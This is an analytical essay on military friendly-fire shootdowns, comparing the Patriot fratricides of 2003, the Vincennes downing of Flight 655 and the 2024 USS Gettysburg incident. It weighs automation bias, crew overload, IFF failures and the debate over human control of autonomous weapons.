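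Riggs's soldiers come closest to supporting the claim, since they had seen many false tracks. But Riggs also describes two batteries that held their fire, and he reports hundreds of false tracks in a war with only 11 US engagements. The gap between those two numbers does not measure the crews' skepticism, because many of the tracks may have vanished or threatened nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with "absolute trust".

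There is good evidence that the Army trained crews to trust Patriot, but much less evidence that excessive trust, rather than missing information or lack of time, was the deciding factor in either shot.

### The recommended reprimand

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not stopping the engagement after the missiles had launched. Central Command saw no need for discipline, although NBC News reported procedural violations.

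Hawley objects that the board showed hindsight bias, judging a mistake easier to see than it was because one knows the outcome. The investigators knew that White's jet was in the missiles' path, but the tactical director was working from two batteries' reports of a ballistic missile. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

He also argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. This is a strong defense because the Army itself criticized that training. It would be unfair to punish an officer for trusting the system without question if his superiors had taught him to.

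The tactical director's order to ready the launchers is harder to defend. His job included knowing which mode the batteries were in, and he could know that without doubting the computer's label. But the commanders' standby rule had made the mistake easier to make. It is impossible to judge how much of the fault was his without knowing which procedures the soldiers violated.

White's father Dennis, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. He told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

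### When every safeguard depended on one transponder

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss but said little about how they depended on each other. In his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) tried to work out those dependencies. He used a method developed by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, that treats an accident as a failure of control. To control something safely, a person or organization needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate idea of what is going on. An accident can happen when that idea is wrong, even if everyone follows the rules.

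The method starts with the physical event and works upward, asking at each level what people believed and why their decisions made sense to them. McCarthy examined seven levels, from the two crews to the headquarters that commanded the whole war. He concluded that:

- the Patriot crew believed Mode 4 would be enough to identify a friendly aircraft;
- the Tornado's crew believed their transponder was working;
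- the RAF air wing relied on a check before engine start and assumed that the pilots would learn of any later fault;
- battalion headquarters may have thought that the battery could safely work alone because IFF would still identify friendly aircraft.

All four beliefs depended on the same transponder. The battery already lacked its other means of identification, the Mode 1 codes and the data link. The likely power failure in the Tornado therefore removed the battery's last means of identifying it, without warning the crew. This point is McCarthy's main addition to the British list, which includes the faulty transponder as one of eight items.

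He also traces some of the battery's problems to decisions higher up. The missing communications equipment did not fully excuse the broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, because headquarters could have sent narrower criteria over the radio relay for the crew to enter by hand. No one reported that the Tornado was not answering IFF queries, although it had flown an entire mission. McCarthy recommended investigating why.

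He recommends training crews to identify targets independently of the computer's label, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little independent information to use. A more skeptical crew might have waited longer, at some risk to themselves, but would still have lacked the codes and the wider air picture.

McCarthy's thesis lists only the two public summaries, from the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board, and three works on accidents and safety as references. He therefore mostly infers the beliefs he describes from what people did. He says the decision to operate the battery without a data link was a conscious one, made to protect nearby troops, but the British summary states only that the equipment was still in transit. Somebody presumably allowed the battery to operate that way, but McCarthy concedes that it is unclear whether battalion headquarters considered the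 danger to friendly aircraft.

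## Did the changes made after 2003 prevent further errors?

The Air Force responded to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 by withdrawing the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Changes to Patriot's software, command posts and training, and to the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, took longer, and the Army only partly carried out some of them. In 2024 the crew of a Navy cruiser made several of the same mistakes with newer equipment.

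### Asking the Air Force first

The crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in self-defense, which did not require Air Force permission. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, a battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically authorized the shot.

The new rule was well suited to preventing errors like the Tornado shootdown. The battery that fired had no data link, and an Air Force controller with a fuller picture might have known that two British jets were returning to Kuwait. The rule would have given White less protection. A controller would have heard two batteries and a battalion command center report a ballistic missile seconds from impact, and might well have approved the launch.

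Asking permission also takes time. If a battery needs the full 100 seconds of Bertuccelli's estimate to prepare a shot, a missile with a three-minute flight would leave 80 seconds for the crew to reach the controller, the controller to check the track and answer, and the interceptor to fly to its target. The rule was therefore dangerous against missiles with short flights, though workable against one with a seven-minute flight, which would leave more than five minutes.

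Hawley thinks crews often had too little time to get permission to fire, so the rule was impractical and in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that war, so nobody died because a crew was waiting for permission. The batteries also fired nothing more, so the absence of a third fratricide is no evidence that the crews or computers had improved.

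It is also unclear how quickly the order reached the batteries. If Riggs's sources were right, Echo Battery still had authority to shoot the day after White's death, and only its officers' distrust of the screen prevented a launch. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

### A larger team to make the decision

The Army wrote a new software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in 2003. It also used the release's operational test to try out a new kind of command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which Hawley compared in 2007 to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, its team at battalion headquarters would decide when to fire, rather than the small crews in the existing control stations. The reason for the change, as Hawley quotes it, was that "two people inside a van" could no longer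 do the job.

A larger team can monitor more airspace, but the Vincennes had a full combat information center and its officers still acted on a false altitude. Extra people help only if someone is assigned to check what the others report, and they may slow the decision. Hawley wrote that the Army first had to prove that the new center could improve the crews' awareness in time, and by enough to make their decisions more accurate.

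Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test and watched the unit prepare for it from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events without reaching the performance the events were supposed to produce. The team also objected to low standards, poor feedback and too little attention to the air battle. During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

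Hawley does not say how many friendly aircraft the crews engaged. Their poor preparation also makes the result hard to interpret, because a well-trained unit might have done much better with the same software and command post. The Army Evaluation Center supported his concern about training when it concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard required.

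Little of this reached the people who had to approve the software. According to Hawley, the request to release it to units reported that all was well and mostly left out the human problems. The Army's testing rules made this omission easier because they treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, not as part of the system's performance. Evaluators could therefore judge the equipment a success even if its crews kept misidentifying aircraft.

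### Teaching crews to doubt the label

In 2017 Hawley reported progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army had added oversight of each decision to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors taught crews how to question the computer's classification and look for evidence for or against it. This training addressed a gap in the F/A-18 case, in which nobody opened the display page showing the track's speed before the launch.

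Other parts of the training had changed much less. The Army had mostly added the new material to old courses without lengthening them much. It still moved soldiers to other jobs before they had mastered the air battle. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The same kinds of error still appeared in operational tests of later Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and crews met situations they had not seen before or specifically trained for. A crew can learn to recognize the false missile track of 2003 and still fail to recognize a new kind of mistake. The Defense Science Board had asked for surprises in training for this reason.

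Hawley gives no dates or error rates for these tests. He had also been recommending longer and harder training for years, so the results supported a position he already held. The results are good evidence that the problem persisted after the reforms, but they cannot show whether it had become rarer.

He doubted that training alone could ever remove it. He described mistakes like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complicated system will eventually produce because its parts interact in unexpected ways. He contrasted Patriot units with air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines, whose staff stay wary through long periods when nothing goes wrong. He thought Patriot units had not reached that standard in 2003 and still had not in 2017.

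### New codes and wider networks

The American military adopted Mode 5 to address the weaknesses of Mode 4. Mode 5's faster-changing codes would not have solved the Tornado's most likely problem, a power failure, because a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode. Mode 5 also cannot help if the equipment on the ground or ship fails to show the reply.

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System is meant to connect air defense radars, launchers and command posts so that a crew can use more than its own battery's radar. In 2007 Hawley listed such a system among the improvements still to come.

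With a network of this kind, the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado could have seen the second British jet, whose IFF was working. In the F/A-18 case, a third Patriot radar might have repeated the mistake of the first two, so connecting a different type of radar would have been a better check. Crews who come to rely on a network also need to know when it has stopped working, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg did not know this.

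### The Gettysburg shoots at its own carrier's jets

The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 it was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had just launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis had fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As the jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired a missile at each.

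The first jet was a tanker that had just refueled the second. Its two crew members saw the missile turn toward them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released a censored version of the 152-page report in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length.

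The crew had two main electronic ways to recognize a friendly jet, and both were unreliable. IFF had intermittently shown old replies, failed to show "M5 video" (presumably Mode 5 replies) and failed to match its data with the network that combines radar tracks from different ships. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Link 16, the data network over which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots.

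If the crew had known that their IFF was broken, they could have discounted a missing reply. But they expected it to work, so a friendly jet that did not reply looked more like an enemy. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working properly. The crew also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and had labeled the two jets "unknown".

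The radar picture was poor as well. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

**Training and planning.** The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The cruiser had rejoined the carrier three days earlier and took no part in planning the strikes. Officers had not sent the air defense plan to every unit involved. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, and he raised his concern with his superiors. One officer in the group told investigators he had wanted more than two days of joint practice at sea.

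Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes a finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have weakened the sailors' understanding of events. The investigators also mentioned distractions on watch. But they found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and blamed them for not challenging the mistake firmly enough.

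Some of the information was probably elsewhere in the group, for example on the carrier that was waiting for the jets to land, which would explain why that finding seems to conflict with the broken equipment. If so, overload is a weak explanation for the failure of the group as a whole, although individual sailors on the cruiser may still have had too much to do. The published findings do not measure anyone's workload.

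At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The delay probably mattered less than its length suggests, because the second missile left the cruiser within about a minute of the first. But the delay left the third jet at risk. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

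The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was wrong given all the information he had, although he did not control some of the events that limited him. He had "low situational awareness", and the team in his combat information center could not help him recover it. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the senior naval commander for Europe and Africa, wrote that he had also failed, because he had not properly assessed the risks building up in the group.

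The table compares these findings with the failures of 1988 and 2003.

| Earlier failure | Did it recur on the Gettysburg? |
|---|---|
| A friendly jet looked like a missile (both Patriot shootdowns) | Yes |
| The crew got no usable IFF reply (Tornado) | Yes, with known faults in the ship's own equipment |
| The crew lacked the wider air picture (Tornado) | Partly; Link 16 had returned but was degraded |
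| The captain relied on a team that did not correct the error (Vincennes) | Yes |
| The crew had missed useful training before deployment (Vincennes) | Yes; the ship and the carrier's aircraft had practiced together too little |
| Someone reported a climbing aircraft as descending (Vincennes) | No such finding |
| An order to get ready caused an unintended launch (F/A-18) | No; the captain decided to fire |
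| The crew had too little time to check (both Patriot shootdowns) | No, according to the investigators |

The public findings do not specify whether software or a sailor first identified the jets as cruise missiles, which is an important gap for a comparison with Patriot. The case therefore cannot count as an example of automation bias, even though the crew trusted equipment that was not working.

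The Navy found that the IFF problem also affected ships other than the Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers. Officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives, but the software repairs were still under way in December 2025. Sailors had operated ships with this fault during two years of combat in the region, more than 20 years after Patriot's IFF failures.

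U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, leaves out the faulty equipment. It gives the causes as a lack of joint training, too little challenge from the crew and poor cohesion in the group. In its statement on the Tornado, Central Command had blamed only the equipment, so each short account covered only part of what needed fixing.

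### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, just after 7 a.m. local time, three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Central Command said it was still investigating the cause.

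Many people at first suspected a ground battery. On the day of the shootdown, Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, called the two Patriot cases of 2003 "eerily similar". The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, said this made sense given the damage to one of the aircraft but could not confirm it. Janes, a defense publisher, called the claim uncorroborated.

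If the report is correct, the incident resembles the 2003 Patriot fratricides much less, because a pilot fired and no battery in automatic mode was involved. Central Command's phrase "air defenses" could mean either a fighter or a ground unit.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) repeats another part of the Journal's account. Iranian drones had recently entered Kuwait, and one had killed six American service members at a port. An unnamed source said Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar picked up more aircraft. The Vincennes crew had also expected an attack, but no official finding supports the idea that such an expectation influenced the Kuwaiti pilot or officials.

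An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command said that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and that Iran had just launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot was in good condition. According to this preliminary assessment, no ship or ground battery was involved.

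Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that an unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16 that crashed in the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Abraham also reports that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

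The new term could cover a pilot mistaking the F-16 for an enemy, or a missile missing its intended target and following the F-16, much as the Patriot interceptor probably homed in on White's jet in 2003. Central Command has not said which of these happened, if either did, and its full investigation continues.

Two fighter pilots made the first kind of mistake over northern Iraq in 1994, when they shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed 26 people. They had flown past the helicopters to look at them but mistook them for Iraqi ones. According to Newdick, the crew of an American radar plane knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but the pilots did not. The Gettysburg investigators found a similar failure to share information. Neither inquiry into the 2026 losses has published findings on communications, IFF, workload or automation.

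| | F-15Es, 2 March 2026 | F-16, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officially stated | Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American jets by mistake | Another US aircraft targeted the jet incorrectly |
| Earlier failure that recurred | Forces fired on friendly aircraft during an enemy attack | An American force targeted one of its own aircraft |
| Earlier failure that did not recur | None ruled out officially; automatic fire by a battery, if the press account is right | A shot from a ship or ground battery, on the preliminary assessment |
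| Not yet public | Who fired, and why | Whether a weapon hit the jet, and why the other aircraft targeted it |

None of these cases tests the Army's reforms of Patriot. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) provides slightly better evidence. Its list, updated on 5 October, covers 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war and identifies only the three F-15Es as hit by friendly fire. It names no aircraft hit by an American Patriot battery. But it relies partly on news reports and does not explain all 45 of the MQ-9 drone losses it lists, so it cannot rule out that a Patriot battery hit a drone by mistake. It also does not say how often Patriot batteries fired or how many friendly aircraft flew near them, both of which are needed to compare their error rate with that of 2003.

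The one specific claim of a later Patriot fratricide comes from Ukraine. Newdick mentions reports that a Patriot missile shot down one of the country's first F-16s because units had failed to coordinate. If the reports are true, a battery again lacked information about a friendly jet nearby. The reports do not establish whether the crew followed the computer's classification or whether the battery was in automatic mode.

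## Were overload and automation to blame in the same way in both cases?

Overload explains much more about the Vincennes shootdown than about the Patriot ones. The cruiser's computers tracked the airliner correctly, but its busy crew passed each other false reports about it. In 2003 the false reports came from the Patriot computers, and the crews accepted them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little information. Patriot's automatic mode was meant to protect crews from overload in a mass attack, but no such attack took place.

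The two Patriot shootdowns differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the Vincennes, so the table separates them.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of information | More than the captain and his air adviser could check | Too little: no data link, no Mode 1 codes, no IFF reply | A few reports, all from the same type of radar |
| Quality of the machine's data | Correct track; probably a stray military code on a separate display | A real aircraft with the wrong label | A missile that probably did not exist |
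| What the crew trusted | Each other's spoken reports | The computer's label, after an IFF check | The label, and other units' reports of it |
| Time available | About four minutes from the first warning, less than one to decide | About one minute | Seconds |
| Who could stop the shot | The captain | The battery's crew | The tactical director, by leaving the launchers on standby |

Trust in automation also played a part in 1988, but mostly outside the ship. The US Department of Defense investigation lists Admiral Less's confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. But he had no usable data link, so his only information from Aegis was what Golf Whiskey told him over the radio. Inside the combat information center, the officers relied on their shipmates instead of looking at the displays.

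The Vincennes and F/A-18 cases are most alike in that nobody checked available data that would have contradicted the report people were repeating. Golf Whiskey could have read the airliner's altitude on the console in front of him, and a Patriot operator could have opened the page that showed the track's speed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such number within reach, only a flight path that fitted the computer's description of a missile.

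### More automation on the Vincennes

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone. Whether more automation on the cruiser would have saved the airliner depends on which job the Navy had automated.

Automating the display would probably have helped most. A large screen that marked the aircraft as climbing would have contradicted the false report of a descent just as Rogers was deciding whether to fire.

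Automatic identification would have had little evidence to use. Admiral Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. The Airbus's weather radar could in principle have provided one, since the ships' receivers could recognize that type of radar, but Fogarty's team found that none of the three American warships had picked it up.

Automatic firing could easily have produced the same result. One of the Vincennes's two close-in guns, which defend a ship at very short range, was already in automatic anti-aircraft mode that morning, with "hold fire" switched on, and the other was out of order. If the crew had also put the long-range missiles under automatic rules, the result would have depended on the rule. One that covered only very high and very fast aircraft, like the rule already in the computers for labeling tracks, would not have applied to Flight 655.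 One based on the standing guidance, which treated any track from Iran as an assumed enemy, might have caused the ship to fire at anything that kept approaching and did not answer. The airliner would have met that description, much as the Tornado met Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

### Why the right altitude was not enough

A correct altitude reading would have shown that the aircraft was not diving, but not that it was an airliner, because F-14s also flew from Bandar Abbas and had to climb after takeoff. Crowe said the aircraft's altitude was consistent with either a hostile or a commercial flight.

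Rogers even counted the aircraft's low altitude against it, since the commercial flights he had seen in the Gulf had flown higher. Flight 655 was low because its trip was short, and its assigned altitude was only 14,000 feet. Fogarty thought that crews would probably see no threat in an aircraft above 25,000 feet, and he proposed telling Iran that the US Navy would presume an airliner harmless only above that height. General Crist rejected the proposal because the International Civil Aviation Organization was already handling the matter. Flight 655 would have looked suspicious by Fogarty's standard all the way to Dubai, even to a crew that read every altitude correctly.

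Altitude was better evidence of the pilot's intent than of the aircraft's identity. The captain of the Sides accepted the F-14 label but still judged the aircraft harmless, using its climb as evidence. A correct altitude report might therefore have saved the airliner even if no one on the Vincennes realized what it was.

### Less automation on Patriot

Switching Patriot to semi-automatic mode would not have helped the Tornado, because the launch already required a human decision. To change the outcome, the Army would also have had to take the labeling away from the computer. The soldiers would then have seen a fast object descending toward them with no IFF reply, on a screen missing most of the information about friendly aircraft. They might have waited longer without the word "missile" on the screen, but they would have had no better way to recognize a British jet.

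The operating mode mattered far more on 2 April. In semi-automatic mode, the tactical director's order to ready the launchers would only have readied them, and someone would then have had to authorize the shot. Two batteries and the command center all believed the track was a missile, so that person might well have authorized it a few seconds later. But those seconds would have been the best chance anyone had to open the display page showing the track's speed.

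The case against going further comes largely from Hawley, who defends near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack despite his criticism of how the Army used it. He sets three conditions:

- Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and build up trust through experience of when it is reliable.
- Crews need real expertise, which comes from practice on hard cases.
- Developers must be able to go back and change a design when tests with people expose a problem.

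He wants expert crews to supervise the machine, but he also calls reliable supervision of complex automation an "unreasonable performance expectation" and is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. He only half admits that these views conflict. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems that are too unreliable to run alone and too automated for people to step in easily. If he is right, expert crews would make fewer mistakes than the crews of 2003 but still make some, and a commander would have to decide whether the incoming missiles justified that risk.

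The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, even though it expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles attacking together. Its public summary does not explain how operators would keep that control in a mass raid. One answer is Hawley's old proposal for automation that crews could turn up or down with the workload, although this adds another setting that someone could forget under pressure.

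### More time in each case

Extra time would have helped the Tornado most because, according to the Ministry of Defence summary, the computer would probably have changed the aircraft's label. But the same delay would have given a real anti-radiation missile time to reach the radar.

Alpha Battery's experience is close to a natural experiment for the F/A-18 shootdown. According to unnamed soldiers, the battery had time to check a similar false missile track and held its fire. It was also in less danger, so time was not the only difference. Even so, this is the best evidence from either war that a little more time could change a crew's decision.

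It is less certain that more time would have helped on the Vincennes. When Rogers turned the key, the aircraft was about 12 miles away, just under two minutes from the ship. By the end of those two minutes it would have leveled off and passed to one side, showing that it was not attacking, but a real attacker would have been within missile range throughout. Extra minutes earlier in the flight would have been safer, but correct altitudes had been going out on net 15 for about three minutes and nobody had used them to challenge the F-14 label. The gun battle also continued for nine minutes after the launch, so a short delay would not have freed Rogers from it.

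Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell a commercial aircraft from a hostile one, and the United States did not have enough aircraft in the area to provide it continuously. Extra time would have helped much more if a fighter had already been overhead to identify the plane.

### Could better organizations have prevented the shootdowns?

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a small mishap can quickly become a disaster, so somebody at the center needs the authority to act. In a complex system, problems arise that only people on the spot understand, so they need the authority instead. No organization can fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable.

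The American forces in Iraq faced this dilemma within two weeks. An isolated battery with authority to defend itself shot down the Tornado. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took that authority away, and batteries then had to ask permission to fire, which might take longer than the time they had.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best. It required a false track, a battery in automatic mode, a standby rule meant as a safeguard, an ambiguous order and a real jet close to the area the interceptors were searching. The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example because its main factor was Patriot's tendency to mislabel aircraft, which tests had shown for years, so it is hard to call unforeseeable.

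Perrow's theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen. It is compatible with one fratricide in a war or with 20, so it cannot show whether a reform is worth making.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They study organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They attribute this record to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, learning from failures, and moving authority between the center and the front line as the situation changes. The last habit directly counters Perrow's argument, because it means an organization doesn't have to choose one arrangement permanently.

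By this standard the Vincennes had the right structure on paper. Rogers let subordinates act on their own judgment and put his best air-warfare officer beside him, but the crew lacked the habit of checking. The Navy's record also shows that reliability spreads poorly from one crew to another. The Navy runs the admired carriers and submarines, but it also ran the Vincennes, and in 2024 the Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier. Hawley notes that several high-reliability organizations had to create separate subcultures, often at odds with the larger services around them. The Army would find that difficult to copy in Patriot units while it keeps moving soldiers to other jobs before they master their Patriot jobs.

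Ding thinks both theories begin too late, with how a military runs a system it already has. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software. In the usual "waterfall" sequence, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers first try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: the controls confuse people, developers don't discover how crews will use the system in practice, and known faults are left because they would cost too much to fix.

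Ding's example of the second problem is the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because the software's timing became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. He concludes that a better organizational culture could not have prevented the deaths. That seems too strong, because an organization that took small failures seriously would have sent the battery the fix sooner.

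On the controls, he quotes Hawley recalling an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding's theory fits parts of both cases well. On the Vincennes, the large screens could not show live altitude and the IFF range gate did not follow the aircraft. Patriot's misclassifications persisted through years of testing. His theory explains much less about why Rogers was fighting gunboats in Iranian waters, or why a battery went to war without its communications equipment.

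### What the cases mean for autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Both sides of the argument can cite Aegis and Patriot, because these systems automated parts of finding and attacking targets long before the talks began.

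Bode and Watts (2021) make the most direct use of the two cases in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They cataloged 28 air defense systems and studied the Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, and the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They argue that militaries have handed one task after another to automation, until the operator is left with a small but impossibly difficult job. In their view, this has made a minimal human role seem normal before any government openly agreed to it.

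They propose that international law require a human operator to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were weak on all three. Their training had neglected false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture, and they had about a minute to decide.

The Vincennes case supports the requirements but not the historical account used to justify them. Aegis left people to identify the type of aircraft and decide whether to fire. They had correct data and several chances to question the F-14 label. Golf Whiskey was doing too many jobs and trusted the men he worked with, but automation had not reduced him to a token role.

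Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect a person to "sit back and do nothing 99 percent of the time, and then leap in". This describes the Patriot operator's problem well, but nobody on the Vincennes was sitting back. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) devotes a chapter to normal accidents and the inevitability of failure. Breaking Defense (2017) also used the Patriot case to illustrate an "illusion of human judgment", in which the person nominally in charge is complacent or inattentive. That is unfair to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who queried the jet's transponder before they fired.

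Other writers doubt that a human decision at the moment of firing is the right safeguard. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a weapon less effective, as with ship self-defense systems that must react faster than people can. The argument is strong for a missile seconds from a ship but weaker for Flight 655, which was on the Vincennes's radar for seven minutes.

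CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, argues that human control works best when it is exercised throughout the targeting process. It cites Afghanistan, where the international force paid more attention to civilian risk when planning operations from 2009, and civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the mission. Air defense crews cannot study a target for days, but earlier decisions could also have done much to save the Tornado. Planners could have chosen another return route, and headquarters could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. After the loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after takeoff. This check could have revealed a failed transponder before the jet came near a Patriot battery.

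In *AI and Autonomy in War*, CNA goes further and judges that the problems people commonly fear from autonomy pose a low real risk of civilian deaths and fratricide, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process. Patriot batteries operated within such a process in 2003, with a battalion and an Air Force authority above them, but two of the 11 American engagements were still mistakes.

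Newer AI may also fail in less familiar ways. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* uses the 2003 shootdowns to argue that computers can remove some human errors while adding new ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts newer AI with Aegis and Patriot, whose software follows fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace why an input led to a particular output.

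That advantage depends on someone recording the input. Analysts could reconstruct the Vincennes's data almost second by second, but the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 reportedly had no working data recorder. Hawley attributes the battalion's false track to electromagnetic interference, but no published data show how the interference produced it. A learning system with good records might be easier to investigate than a rule-based system with no records.

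### The missing successes

All these arguments rest on a handful of events that people study because they ended badly. This creates a selection problem. To show that overload causes wrong shots, an investigator would need to know that

P(wrong shot | overload) > P(wrong shot | no overload),

where P means probability and the line means "given". A study of the Vincennes can show only that overload was present when a wrong shot occurred. If overloaded crews in the Gulf made correct decisions every week, the same fact would mean much less.

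Some correct decisions are on record. American ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, and Fogarty's report mentions no wrongful shot among them. The closest comparison with what Rogers thought he was facing is the seven challenges to Iranian F-14s, but seven encounters are too few to show that mistakes were rare. If each carried the same risk, seven without a mistake would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true error rate as high as 35%. For all 150 challenges, the limit would be about 2%. The figures also omit how busy each crew was, and few if any of the crews were in a gun battle.

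The Patriot data are just as limited. If the 11 American engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their 18% error rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They were probably not independent, because they all involved the same training and software.

Theorists' choice of cases also creates selection problems. Bode and Watts examined four sets of failures in detail, while high-reliability researchers mostly study organizations already known for safety. Ding does better by including a success, software that helped run the 2021 Kabul airlift and that its developers had repeatedly revised with users. But this is only one success, in a very different job, so it provides a limited comparison.

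Secrecy makes the comparison harder. The fullest American reports on Patriot are classified, and the published version of Fogarty's report omits most of the rules of engagement. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the Vincennes crew saw than what the Patriot crews saw. This may make the human errors of 1988 and the machine errors of 2003 look more different than they were.

Exercises could supply some of the missing data on correct decisions. Fogarty suggested that the Navy fly some of its target drones like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, close to others simulating attackers. If observers scored every decision and varied the crews' workload, they could count correct decisions to fire or hold fire as well as mistakes. No public study of either case contains such a count.
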